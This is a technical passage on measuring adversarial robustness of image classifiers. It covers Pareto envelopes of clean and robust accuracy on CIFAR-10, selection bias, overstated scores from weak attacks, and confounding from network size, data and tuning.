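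In *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning*, Súkeník and Lampert (2022) compared the models that no other model dominates on a finite sample with those that none dominates on the full distribution. They proved that, with enough data, every truly undominated model has a close counterpart among those that look undominated on the sample. But a model can look undominated on the sample without being close to any truly undominated one. The theorem guarantees only that, compared with any truly undominated model, a model that looks undominated on the sample is nearly as good on at least one measure.

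For example, suppose models A and B both have a true clean accuracy of 94%, but A has a robust accuracy of 70% and B has 50%, so A dominates B. If B gets one more clean test image right than A, neither dominates the other, and B becomes a corner as long as no other model beats it on both measures. A larger test set doesn't solve this, because models with equal true accuracy rarely score exactly the same on a sample.

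The false corner hardly moves the staircase, because B sets its height only across the 0.01 points of clean accuracy by which it leads. If every measured accuracy is within e points of the truth, the measured staircase Ŝ satisfies

$$S(a+e)-e\;\le\;\hat S(a)\;\le\;S(a-e)+e,$$

where S is the staircase through the true accuracies. A reader can therefore trust the curve's approximate position more than the list of models on it. Someone who picks B from the list loses 20 points of robust accuracy.

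### Selecting on one set of images and measuring on another

The usual way to correct for a model winning by luck is to choose the best model on one set of images, the validation set, and measure it on another, the test set. This removes the selection bias when models are compared on a single measure. When they are compared on two, some models that were undominated on the validation set turn out to be dominated on the test set, and it is unclear which of them the test envelope should include. *Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to study this problem explicitly.

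Deleting the dominated models at this point would bring the bias back, because the same test set would again be used both to select models and to measure them. Researchers could exploit this by submitting every model their method had trained and keeping those that did best on the test set. The deletion might also remove a model that someone would have chosen before seeing the test results.

Feurer and colleagues draw two fronts through the models that the validation set selected. The optimistic front keeps the models that no other selected model dominates on the test set. The pessimistic front keeps those that dominate no other selected model there, so it shows the worst choices a user could make among them. If the selected models still don't dominate one another on the test set, the two fronts are the same.

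They compare fronts by hypervolume, the size of the region that a front's points dominate, measured from a fixed reference point. With two accuracies and a reference point of zero for both, it is the area under the staircase. For the CIFAR-10 envelope, with accuracies written as fractions, it is

$$0.9368\times0.7371+0.0151\times0.6971+0.0004\times0.6806\approx0.701.$$

The first term is the rectangle below WideResNet-94-16. The other two are the strips that MixedNUTS and Adaptive Smoothing add to its right. A model with 100% on both measures would have a hypervolume of 1.

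Feurer and colleagues tested their fronts on a small dataset about credit risk, with no attacker. Their two measures were precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds). They tried random settings for two kinds of model, a random forest and a linear classifier, and recorded these hypervolumes:

| Settings tried | Forest, validation | Forest, pessimistic test | Forest, optimistic test | Linear, validation | Linear, pessimistic test | Linear, optimistic test |
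|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5660 | 0.5651 | 0.5833 | 0.5804 | 0.5970 | 0.5989 |
| 100 | 0.6357 | 0.5972 | 0.6128 | 0.5943 | 0.5628 | 0.5798 |
| 200 | 0.6426 | 0.6060 | 0.6272 | 0.6330 | 0.5860 | 0.5994 |
| 500 | 0.6563 | 0.5721 | 0.6382 | 0.6340 | 0.5641 | 0.5918 |

Going from 200 to 500 settings raised the forest's validation hypervolume from 0.6426 to 0.6563, but the pessimistic test value fell from 0.6060 to 0.5721. The optimistic value rose, so the longer search improved the best available choices. However, it also selected some poor models that could not be distinguished from the good ones by their validation scores. The gap between the optimistic and pessimistic fronts reached about a tenth of the optimistic hypervolume.

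Increasing the number of settings tenfold raised the linear classifier's validation value from 0.5804 to 0.6340, but its optimistic and pessimistic test values both ended lower than they started. On validation data, the forest looks better than the linear classifier from 100 settings onwards. The test fronts support this at 100 and 200 settings, where the forest's pessimistic value is higher than the linear classifier's optimistic value, but not at 500.

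The experiment used one small dataset with one split into training, validation and test data, so the sizes of these effects don't carry over to CIFAR-10, but the procedure does. A leaderboard envelope uses the same 10,000 images to select models and measure their accuracies. Anyone with the per-image results could split the images in half, find the corners on one half and plot their accuracies on the other.

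### Reusing the test set during development

Models have often been through another round of selection before they reach a leaderboard. Developers save copies of a network during training, called checkpoints, and try many settings. If they choose among these by test accuracy, the score they publish is already the highest of several.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that the choice of checkpoint matters a great deal in adversarial training. Undefended networks usually keep improving on test images as long as training continues. But in adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack peaked at 56.8% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, accuracy under attack fell by 22.8 points.

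Inconsistent choice of checkpoints had distorted comparisons between defences. TRADES was reported to reach 56.6% against the same attack on CIFAR-10, and researchers generally regarded it as a substantial improvement on plain adversarial training. Rice and colleagues found that this figure depended on taking the checkpoint with the best test results. When they trained TRADES to the end, it reached only 49.4%. Plain adversarial training, given the same choice of checkpoint, reached 56.8%. An envelope that included TRADES at its peak and plain adversarial training at its end would have shown TRADES eight points ahead because its checkpoint came from earlier in training.

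Most of those eight points, however, come from a real improvement in the network rather than luck on the test images. Rice and colleagues got 53.1% robust accuracy when they chose the checkpoint with a separate validation set and 53.3% when they chose the one that did best on the test set, a difference of 0.2 points.

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that choosing checkpoints with held-out validation images has since become the default. With 20 million generated training images, the best checkpoint came at the end of training, so choosing among checkpoints could add little. WideResNet-94-16 used 300 million generated images, so a lucky choice of checkpoint probably did little to raise its score.

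Test-set reuse across a whole research field is harder to rule out, because each group designs its models after seeing which earlier ones scored well. Mania and colleagues give the theoretical range for the largest error among k models evaluated on n test images. It is on the order of √(log k / n) if the models are chosen without looking at test results, and can grow to the order of √(k/n) if each model can depend on the test results of earlier ones. For 98 models and 10,000 images, these are about 2 and 10 percentage points, ignoring constant factors.

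The evidence points to the mild end of that range. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) re-tested existing models on newly collected test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy dropped, but the models that did better on the old test sets also did better on the new ones, which would be unlikely if their advantage came from fitting the old images. CIFAR-10 models showed no more of this kind of overfitting than ImageNet models, although researchers had probably tuned more heavily on CIFAR-10. Mania and colleagues attribute part of the stability to similarity between the models. These results concern clean accuracy, and robust accuracy could behave differently, but they don't suggest an error of many points.

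### When the attack is too weak

Using more test images reduces random error but doesn't correct the error caused by a weak attack. Accuracy under attack can only overstate robust accuracy, and the overstatement varies a lot from one defence to another. Suppose ten defences all have 60% robust accuracy, and the measured accuracy is 0.1 points too high for nine of them and 15 points too high for the tenth. The average score is then 1.6 points too high, but the best score, which belongs to the defence that the attack handles worst, is 15 points too high.

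One example on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard is MeanSparse, which modifies an already trained network by flattening small variations in its internal features around their mean. Applying it to WideResNet-94-16 lowered clean accuracy from 93.68% to 93.60% and seemed to raise robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An adapted attack, which replaces the flattening step with a smoother substitute when computing gradients, lowered the modified network's robust accuracy to 73.10%. The original network therefore dominates the modified one, with higher clean and robust accuracy.

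MeanSparse also appeared to raise the robust accuracy of RaWideResNet-70-16, from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the modified network's robust accuracy fell to 68.94% under the stronger attack. The modification lowered clean accuracy slightly as well, so the original network again dominates the modified one.

With the AutoAttack figures and the best known ones from RobustBench, one can draw the envelope twice:

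| Required clean accuracy (%) | Envelope from AutoAttack figures | Envelope from best known figures |
|---|---|---|
| 93.60 | 75.28 (MeanSparse) | 73.71 (WideResNet-94-16) |
| 93.68 | 73.71 (WideResNet-94-16) | 73.71 (WideResNet-94-16) |
| 93.70 | 71.28 (Stable Neural ODE) | 69.71 (MixedNUTS) |
| 94.00 | 70.08 (MixedNUTS) | 69.71 (MixedNUTS) |
| 95.20 | 68.06 (Adaptive Smoothing) | 68.06 (Adaptive Smoothing) |

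Two of the five corners of the AutoAttack envelope, MeanSparse and Stable Neural ODE, are corners only because AutoAttack overestimates their robustness. Stable Neural ODE's accuracy falls from 71.28% to 64.20% under perturbations made for the network it was based on. Still, AutoAttack is a strong standard test, and for 82 of the 98 defended models the best known estimate of robust accuracy is the AutoAttack figure.

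Corrections like these can take a long time to reach other publications. In July 2026, two years after MeanSparse appeared, Bunzel still named it the most robust model on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%. The error hardly affects Bunzel's argument, which is about clean accuracy, because MeanSparse and the network it modifies have almost the same clean accuracy. But a reader who used that figure as the top of an envelope would set the top 1.57 points too high.

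### A claim of 78%

A much larger error almost led to a new record. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) described a network that looks at several noisy, lower-resolution copies of an image at once and combines predictions from several of its internal layers. They reported about 72% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, and about 78% with some. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 48% and 51%. If the 78% had been correct, the model would have led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for robustness by more than four points.

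Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its creators' released code and got 62% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Attacks adapted to the defence reduced accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. They tested 100 images per dataset, so each result has a standard error of 3 to 5 points, far smaller than the 51-point drop on CIFAR-10. Nobody outside the original team could test the 78% model, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released it.

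Zhang and colleagues applied an existing check that retrains a network's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example within the budget. A sound attack should then succeed on nearly every image, so the original evaluation's 60% success rate was a warning sign.

Fort found that the first version of the re-evaluation also had a bug. It allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget, which made the defence look even weaker than it is. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy only if the attack stays within the budget, so Zhang and colleagues now save the perturbed images and check them with a separate program.

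This defence could have become a corner of an envelope built from the numbers in published papers, but not of one built from RobustBench entries, because RobustBench doesn't accept randomized classifiers.

### How large the corrections usually are

For ordinary adversarially trained networks, the remaining error seems small. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, ran 17 attacks on ten of the best CIFAR-10 models and counted an image as robust only if all 17 failed. For the nine single networks, this lowered robust accuracy by 0.07 to 0.18 points compared with AutoAttack, which is less than the standard error from the test images.

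The tenth model, Adaptive Smoothing, combines several networks. Its robust accuracy fell by 0.99 points, from 68.06% to 67.07%, which moved it from third to fifth among the ten. It is also the only one of the envelope's three corners that Xie and colleagues tested. It remains a corner because no other defended model has higher clean accuracy, but the corner should be about a point lower.

The models with large corrections mostly add an unusual component to a trained network or combine several networks. AutoAttack's fixed settings suit plain networks, and its designers could not have anticipated every new component. Developers might also try unusual designs to get past the existing envelope, so badly measured models are likely to be more common at the corners than in the rest of the collection.

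Mixing figures from attacks of different strength has a similar effect. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a lighter version of AutoAttack that omits one of the four attacks and runs 40 steps instead of 100. The resulting accuracies are about half a point higher than RobustBench's. Models tested with the lighter attack can still be compared fairly with each other. But adding them to an envelope built from RobustBench figures would give each an advantage of about half a point, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring models on the leaderboard.

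Taking the best result over several attacks doesn't create this selection bias, because an extra attack can only bring a model's measured accuracy closer to the truth. The bias arises when models are added, since one can set the envelope on an overstated score. *AttackBench*, the test system described in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), runs many attacks on the same model, draws a lower envelope through their results, and scores each attack by the area between its own curve and that envelope.

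### Why an average is less sensitive than an envelope

If one model in a collection of k has its robust accuracy overstated by b points, the collection's average robust accuracy rises by b/k. The envelope does not change if other models still dominate the overstated one. But if the overstated model is already the most robust, the top of the envelope rises by the full b, regardless of k.

On the CIFAR-10 board, replacing the AutoAttack figures with the best known ones lowers the average over the 98 defended models by 0.25 points, from 53.44% to about 53.2%, but lowers the top of the envelope by 1.57 points. The largest single correction, 11.10 points, does not change the envelope because the model, which has 79.28% clean accuracy, was already far below it. The MeanSparse correction is only a fifth as large, but it removes the envelope's highest corner.

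Adding the 78% claim to the board would have raised the average by a quarter of a point and the top of the envelope by 4.3 points.

Random errors also do less harm to an average, although the errors that all models share because they use the same test set don't cancel. With ρ = 0.6, the average score of ten equally good models has a standard error about 80% as large as a single model's, but it is unbiased.

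The average still can't replace the envelope, because it includes models that nobody should choose. Daouia and colleagues' second-best version of the staircase keeps the focus on good models and can tolerate one bad measurement at each point. With the uncorrected AutoAttack figures, it gives 73.71% at a required clean accuracy of 93.6%, which is exactly the height of the corrected envelope. This match is partly luck, because the second-best version is lower than the true envelope where all the figures are right, and it would fail if two models in the same place were overstated.

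A more direct remedy is to attack the corner models harder. Lowering the robust accuracy of any other model never changes the staircase, so the whole collection doesn't need re-testing. One can attack each corner with methods designed for that defence, redraw the envelope with the new figures, and repeat if other models have become corners. On the CIFAR-10 board, using the best known figures for the five AutoAttack corners removes both false ones, and no untested model takes their place, so the other 93 defended models could have kept their AutoAttack scores.

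## Differences in data, architecture and tuning that the envelope hides

A corner of the envelope would be hard to interpret even if every accuracy on a leaderboard were exactly right. Each corner comes from a particular defence, network, set of training images, training schedule and amount of tuning, and neighbouring corners usually differ in several of these. Because the defence is the part with a name, readers tend to credit it with the whole difference.

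### What went into the leading models

RobustBench standardises the test but leaves the training to each team. Croce and colleagues describe its goal as measuring the robustness of the submitted models as accurately as a reasonable computing budget allows. The table shows eight of the ten most robust CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench and omits two that are MeanSparse modifications of networks already in the table. In a name such as WideResNet-94-16, 94 is the depth in layers and 16 is a multiplier for the width. The number of weights is roughly proportional to the depth times the square of the width. "Diffusion recipe" refers to the method of *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, which trains on images from a generative model. DKL is a 2024 defence with a different loss function.

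| Model | Network | Synthetic training images (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| WideResNet-82-8 | WideResNet-82-8 | 300 | 93.11 | 71.59 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| Diffusion recipe, large | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| MixedNUTS | ResNet-152 and WideResNet-70-16 | 50, for the robust network | 95.19 | 69.71 |
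| Adaptive Smoothing | ResNet-152, WideResNet-70-16 and a mixing network | 50, for the robust network | 95.23 | 68.06 |
| DKL | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 | 92.16 | 67.73 |
| Diffusion recipe, small | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 | 92.44 | 67.31 |

The top model has about ten times as many weights as the two at the bottom. It trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the number in CIFAR-10's own training set of 50,000. The leaderboard's extra-data column lists this model as using none, and only a note under the entry's title mentions the synthetic images, so filtering out models with extra data would not remove it.

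Robust accuracy can depend on which synthetic images are used as well as how many. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) sorted six million generated images by how close they seemed to real CIFAR-10 images and divided them into ten equal groups. It then adversarially trained the same ResNet-18 architecture on each group together with the real images, and robust accuracy differed by up to four points between groups.

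The leaderboard doesn't list training length or the number of settings each team tried, although both matter. In the diffusion recipe's experiments, training without generated images produced the best checkpoint at about epoch 87 of 400, but a short run with 20 million generated images left the network undertrained. The right length therefore depends on the data, so training every method for the same number of epochs would not make a comparison fair.

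Extra resources, such as a larger network, often raise both clean and robust accuracy, whereas a defence's trade-off setting normally raises one and lowers the other. RobustBench lists four networks that share a 2021 recipe and one million synthetic images. The smallest, a PreActResNet-18, has 83.53% clean and 56.66% robust accuracy. WideResNet-28-10 has 87.33% and 60.73%, WideResNet-70-16 has 88.54% and 64.20%, and WideResNet-106-16 has 88.50% and 64.58%. If the four were listed as different defences, the last two would seem to have made the first two obsolete, even though all four use the same recipe.

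Data has a similar effect. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) split the then-current leaderboard into models with and without external data. One team had trained a WideResNet-70-16 both ways, and external data raised its clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and its robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. Each of the five best models with external data dominated each of the five best without it. One defence, adversarial weight perturbation, was in both lists, so on a joint plot its model with external data would have dominated its model without.

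### How a larger network creates a false winner

Imagine two defences, A and B, that are equally good. Each has a setting with three levels, and on the same network both give the same results:

| Setting | Small network, A or B (clean / robust, %) | Large network, A or B (clean / robust, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90 / 50 | 93 / 55 |
| Medium | 87 / 55 | 90 / 60 |
| Strong | 84 / 58 | 87 / 63 |

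A's inventors have little computing power and publish the small networks, while B's inventors publish the large ones. B's models then dominate all three of A's, and the envelope consists of B alone. At a required clean accuracy of 90%, B seems to be ten points more robust. That lead is the sum of two differences:

$$r_{B,\text{large}}-r_{A,\text{small}}=\underbrace{(r_{B,\text{large}}-r_{A,\text{large}})}_{\text{defence: }60-60=0}+\underbrace{(r_{A,\text{large}}-r_{A,\text{small}})}_{\text{network: }60-50=10}.$$

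The published models give only the left-hand side. Separating the two terms on the right requires training A on the large network or B on the small one.

Resources can also distort the slope of the envelope. Suppose A's inventors publish only the mild setting on the large network (93 / 55), and B's only the strong setting on the small one (84 / 58). Both models are corners, and moving from the first to the second costs nine points of clean accuracy for three points of robust accuracy. Yet on either network, going from mild to strong costs six points for eight. (Among Su and colleagues' undefended networks, the slope across architectures even had the opposite sign to the slope within a family.)

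The table of leading models includes a milder case of the false winner. On WideResNet-28-10 with 20 million synthetic images, DKL is 0.42 points more robust than the diffusion recipe and 0.28 points less accurate on clean images. Both differences are small enough to be chance. But the diffusion recipe has also been used to train a larger network on 50 million images, and that model beats DKL by 1.09 points in clean accuracy and 2.96 points in robust accuracy. Comparing only the best published model of each defence therefore makes the diffusion recipe look clearly better.

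### Early stopping and weight decay

Two groups studied ordinary training settings in 2020. The best models have gained about 20 points of accuracy since then, but those settings are still part of adversarial training.

Plain adversarial training matched TRADES once Rice and colleagues used the best checkpoint for both methods. It was about a point ahead with the network and attack from the TRADES paper. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match the gains of virtually all recent improvements on plain adversarial training.

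They then looked for something that would beat early stopping. On a smaller network, plain adversarial training reached 53.3% at its best checkpoint. Two penalties on the size of the weights and two ways of altering the training images gave between 51.4% and 53.7%. Adding 500,000 images was the only change that made a large difference, raising the best checkpoint to 59.8%. Any of the competing defences could also have used those additional images.

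Early stopping couldn't be the whole explanation, because the TRADES code already stopped early. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) therefore compared the training settings of 21 published methods. The number of passes over the data ranged from 30 to 300 and the batch size from 32 to 256. The methods also used three values of weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights slightly at every step.

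Pang and colleagues varied such settings one at a time on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and no extra data. For plain adversarial training of a WideResNet-34-10, raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19%. Clean accuracy hardly changed, at 85.87% and 86.07%, so it would not reveal that one of these networks was badly tuned. Doubling the network's width, which roughly quadruples the number of weights, added only another 1.07 points of robust accuracy.

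Weight decay also turns out to have affected the comparison between TRADES and plain adversarial training. The TRADES code used 0.0002, and Rice and colleagues used 0.0005. The two also differed in batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network: while generating attacks, one used statistics from the current batch of images and the other used running averages. Pang and colleagues trained both methods on WideResNet-34-10 with several combinations of these settings:

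| Method | Weight decay | Batch normalisation during attacks | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, its own settings | 0.0002 | running averages | 85.17 | 51.54 |
| Plain, Rice and colleagues' settings | 0.0005 | current batch | 86.07 | 52.19 |
| TRADES, common settings | 0.0005 | running averages | 85.48 | 53.80 |
| Plain, common settings | 0.0005 | running averages | 87.38 | 51.93 |

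With each method's usual settings, plain adversarial training dominates TRADES. When both use the same settings, neither dominates, because TRADES has 1.87 points more robust accuracy but 1.90 points less clean accuracy. The first comparison makes TRADES look useless, but the second shows that it offers a different trade-off.

On the larger WideResNet-34-20, changing only the weight decay raised TRADES from 85.48% clean and 50.59% robust accuracy to 86.43% and 54.39%. With this change, the 2019 method beat the best model without extra data on the AutoAttack list of the time, which had 53.74% robust accuracy. Random starting points made far less difference. Over five runs on WideResNet-34-10, the standard deviation of TRADES's robust accuracy was 0.10 percentage points.

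A network's architecture matters as well as its size. With identical training, DenseNet-121 scored about three points higher than ResNet-18 on both clean and robust accuracy, although it has fewer weights. Pang and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to other datasets.

### Retuning certified training

Weak baselines are also a problem in certified training, which trains a network so that a separate program can prove its answers robust. A standard method, interval bound propagation (IBP), tracks the range of values each part of the network can take when the input varies within the budget. For example, suppose a network outputs 2 − r(x₁ + x₂), where r replaces negative numbers with zero and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum is between −2 and 2, so r(x₁ + x₂) is between 0 and 2, and the output can't be negative. IBP trains the network on the worst case that these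 ranges allow.

Later methods reported higher certified accuracy than IBP, but the papers introducing them often copied the older results from publications that had used different verifiers and training schedules. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) reimplemented IBP and five other methods in one codebase, with one architecture and one verifier. It also fixed errors in the handling of batch normalisation and tuned every method systematically. The table compares IBP's certified accuracy with that of the best of the other five methods, before and after these changes. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

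| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | IBP, published → retuned (%) | Best other method, published → retuned (%) | Lead over IBP, published → retuned (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.95 → 98.26 | 98.39 → 98.52 | 0.44 → 0.26 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10 → 93.80 | 93.62 → 93.95 | 0.52 → 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85 → 55.99 | 63.24 → 64.41 | 10.39 → 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97 → 35.28 | 35.44 → 35.41 | 0.47 → 0.13 |
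| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87 → 19.82 | 26.09 → 27.73 | 8.22 → 7.91 |

For MNIST at 0.3, Mao and colleagues report that the lead, expressed as a relative difference in certified error, fell from 8.15% to 2.48%. The remaining lead is 15 images out of 10,000. Their counts of how many of six certified models succeed on each image imply that two models disagree on about 160 images on average. The standard error of a difference is therefore about 13 images, so the lead could easily be due to chance. Two of the newer methods, SABR and STAPS, ended up with lower certified accuracy than IBP, although both led it in the published figures.

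The large leads remained after retuning. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best newer method is still more than eight points ahead of IBP. At 8/255 its lead in certified accuracy has nearly vanished, but its clean accuracy is 54.28% against IBP's 48.51%, a larger gap than in the published results. Retuning therefore showed that some of the reported progress was false, but not that the newer methods were worthless. Mao and colleagues suspect that similar problems affect comparisons of randomized smoothing, where architectures and training procedures also vary widely.

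### Twenty-one entries on one network

In *FastAT Benchmark* (April 2026), the most recent controlled comparison, Pan and Yao retrained methods for fast adversarial training, most of which replace the many-step attack inside the training loop with a single step. On CIFAR-10, they trained every method on a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with the same optimiser and no external or synthetic data. They ran each method from three random starting points and chose checkpoints using 1,000 held-out images.

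Under these conditions, eight of the 21 entries have AutoAttack accuracies within 1.34 points of each other, from 49.15% to 50.49%. By comparison, the four RobustBench networks that shared one recipe differed by almost eight points because of size alone. Some differences between the methods remain. For example, GAT, a single-step method, has 85.10% clean and 49.15% robust accuracy and dominates more than half of the other entries.

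The method with the highest robust accuracy is multi-step adversarial training with weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's weights during training. Averaging lowers the method's clean accuracy from 85.35% to 82.36% and raises its robust accuracy from 44.33% to 50.49%. Pan and Yao write that they applied averaging to every method, but their separate entry for the averaged version shows that they left it out of the plain multi-step baseline.

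This affects one of their main conclusions, that good single-step methods match or surpass multi-step training in much less training time. On CIFAR-10, the best single-step method beats the baseline without averaging by almost six points. It reaches 50.10%, which is 0.39 points below the baseline with averaging, in about 40% of the training time. Most of the apparent gain in robustness therefore comes from averaging.

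Using the same settings for every method can also put some at a disadvantage. ELLE averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, which would be consistent with two runs near 47% and one that collapsed to about 3%. NuAT was the best single-step method on CIFAR-10 but one of the worst on CIFAR-100, where its results varied greatly between runs. Different settings might have prevented these failures. Pang and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried different activation functions, the simple non-linear functions inside a network. Several did much worse with the usual weight decay than with a tenth of it.

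Pan and Yao used the same settings for every method, while Mao and colleagues tuned each method separately. Using the same settings shows how the methods perform under one recipe and takes fewer resources. Separate tuning is better for judging how well each method can perform, as long as every method gets a similar amount of tuning.

### How much of the accuracy loss comes from the architecture

The same confounding affects estimates of what robustness costs in clean accuracy. The table breaks down Bunzel's comparison of 186 defended models with undefended ones by leaderboard, giving the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points:

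| Leaderboard | Defended models | Loss against the best undefended model | Loss against a matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 (30 models) |

On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, more than a third of the 12-point loss disappears when the undefended network has a similar architecture. (Some of Bunzel's figure captions contradict these tables. One puts the highest clean accuracy of any defended CIFAR-10 model at 64%, when the average is 87.49%.)

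The matched figures are approximate because 94 of the 184 matches are proxies. When Bunzel could find no published accuracy for an architecture, the match uses that of a related one. For example, WideResNet-70-16 is matched to the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which has 95.34% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is lower than the 96.00% reference for the smaller WideResNet-28-10, so the accuracy loss for WideResNet-70-16 is probably understated.

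One proxy reference for CIFAR-100 looks like a mistake. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% clean accuracy, and Bunzel puts it 20.21 points below its reference, so the reference must be 95.34%. That is exactly the accuracy of WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, whereas WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The 13.96-point gap from exact matches is a safer estimate for CIFAR-100, although it covers only ten models.

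Bunzel writes that the matched comparison isolates the effect of adversarial training from architectural differences. It removes much of the architectural difference, but not differences in data or tuning. The large diffusion-recipe network was trained on 50 million synthetic images, while its reference accuracy comes from an undefended network in a 2016 paper. If synthetic images also improve the accuracy of undefended networks, the defence lowers accuracy by more than the matched figure.

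### A parallel in algorithmic fairness

Research on fair classifiers had a similar problem, which a large experiment mostly resolved. A model that predicts income, for example, may make errors at different rates for different demographic groups. The simplest remedy, postprocessing, leaves the trained model unchanged and sets a separate threshold on its scores for each group. Hundreds of later papers proposed more complex methods and reported better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness.

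Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, identified two faults in these comparisons. The elaborate methods often started from a better base model than the postprocessed one. They also usually made error rates only roughly equal, whereas researchers typically applied postprocessing to make them exactly equal, which costs more accuracy. Cruz and Hardt measure the remaining inequality by the smallest r for which

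$$\max_{y\in\{0,1\}}\Big(P[\hat Y=1\mid S=a,\,Y=y]-P[\hat Y=1\mid S=b,\,Y=y]\Big)\le r$$

holds for every pair of groups a and b. Here S is the group, Y the true outcome and Ŷ the prediction.

"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" introduced unprocessing to compare base models. The technique takes a model produced by a fairness method and chooses new group thresholds for accuracy alone, with no limit on the fairness violation r. This estimates how accurate the underlying scores are without the fairness constraint. Ordinary postprocessing can then bring those scores to any desired r, so that two methods can be compared at the same level of fairness.

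Cruz and Hardt trained 50 versions of each of 20 algorithms in each of 11 test scenarios, for a total of 11,000 models. In each scenario they picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, ignoring fairness, and postprocessed it to many values of r. This one model's curve matched or dominated all the other models, within the margin of error. The competing methods had an advantage, because each of their frontiers could draw on up to 50 models.

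On three of the five census datasets in the main experiment, a fairness method produced the most accurate base model. Simple thresholds on that model's better scores could then set the level of fairness. Cruz and Hardt suggest computing time as one possible reason, since some fairness methods take about ten times as long to train as the plain model. They also cite similar findings about weak baselines in information retrieval, image generation and recommender systems.

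Their result concerns tabular data, where standard models probably come close to the best possible scores. Theory predicts that postprocessing is nearly optimal in that case, so the result doesn't show that all adversarial defences are equally good. Adversarial training also has no known equivalent of unprocessing. The defence shapes the network's weights throughout training, so nobody can recover the undefended network by moving a threshold. Researchers have to retrain the competing methods with comparable resources, which takes far more compute.

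### Choosing a model and crediting a method

Why one model is better than another doesn't matter to someone who will download a finished model and use it as it is. That person should also compare its clean accuracy with that of the best undefended model they could deploy instead, so on CIFAR-10 the relevant kind of figure is Bunzel's 12-point average, not the 7.59.

Even this buyer has to pay to run the network, and a device with limited memory may not have room for the largest models. The buyer can therefore remove every model that is too large or too slow and draw a new envelope through the rest.

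The reply fails when someone uses the envelope to decide which method is better. A researcher who abandoned DKL because the large diffusion-recipe model dominates it would be reacting mainly to a larger network and more images. Many buyers also have to choose a training method, because they need a classifier for their own pictures. A hospital can't use a CIFAR-10 model to read X-rays, so it has to train a network with the images and hardware it has. Leaderboard results at equal network size and image count suggest that DKL would be about as promising a starting point as the diffusion recipe.

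## Whether the envelope shows a limit on what is possible

An envelope can also be too low. Each of its corners is a classifier that someone has trained, so with exact measurements the best-possible frontier is at least as high as the staircase at every required clean accuracy:

$$S(a)\;\le\;F_\varepsilon(a).$$

There is no matching guarantee from above. A collection contains only the classifiers that someone thought of, could afford to train and then published, and a better one may be missing. (With real measurements even this inequality can fail, because weak attacks and lucky scores push the staircase up.)

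### The CIFAR-10 envelope from 2018 to 2024

RobustBench lists a venue and year for every defended model, so one can redraw the staircase for the end of each year. The table gives its height, in per cent, at three required clean accuracies, using the best known robust accuracies. The zeros come from the leaderboard's undefended network, which is included in every year.

| Year | At least 85% clean | At least 90% clean | At least 93% clean |
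|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 2019 | 59.53 | 36.45 | 0 |
| 2020 | 65.87 | 65.87 | 0.26 |
| 2021 | 66.56 | 66.56 | 64.20 |
| 2022 | 66.56 | 66.56 | 64.20 |
| 2023 | 71.07 | 71.07 | 71.07 |
| 2024 | 73.71 | 73.71 | 73.71 |

The photographs and the budget stayed the same throughout, so the best-possible frontier didn't move. Apart from measurement error, a classifier with 93% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy was already possible in 2018, when the staircase was at zero robust accuracy for 93% clean accuracy.

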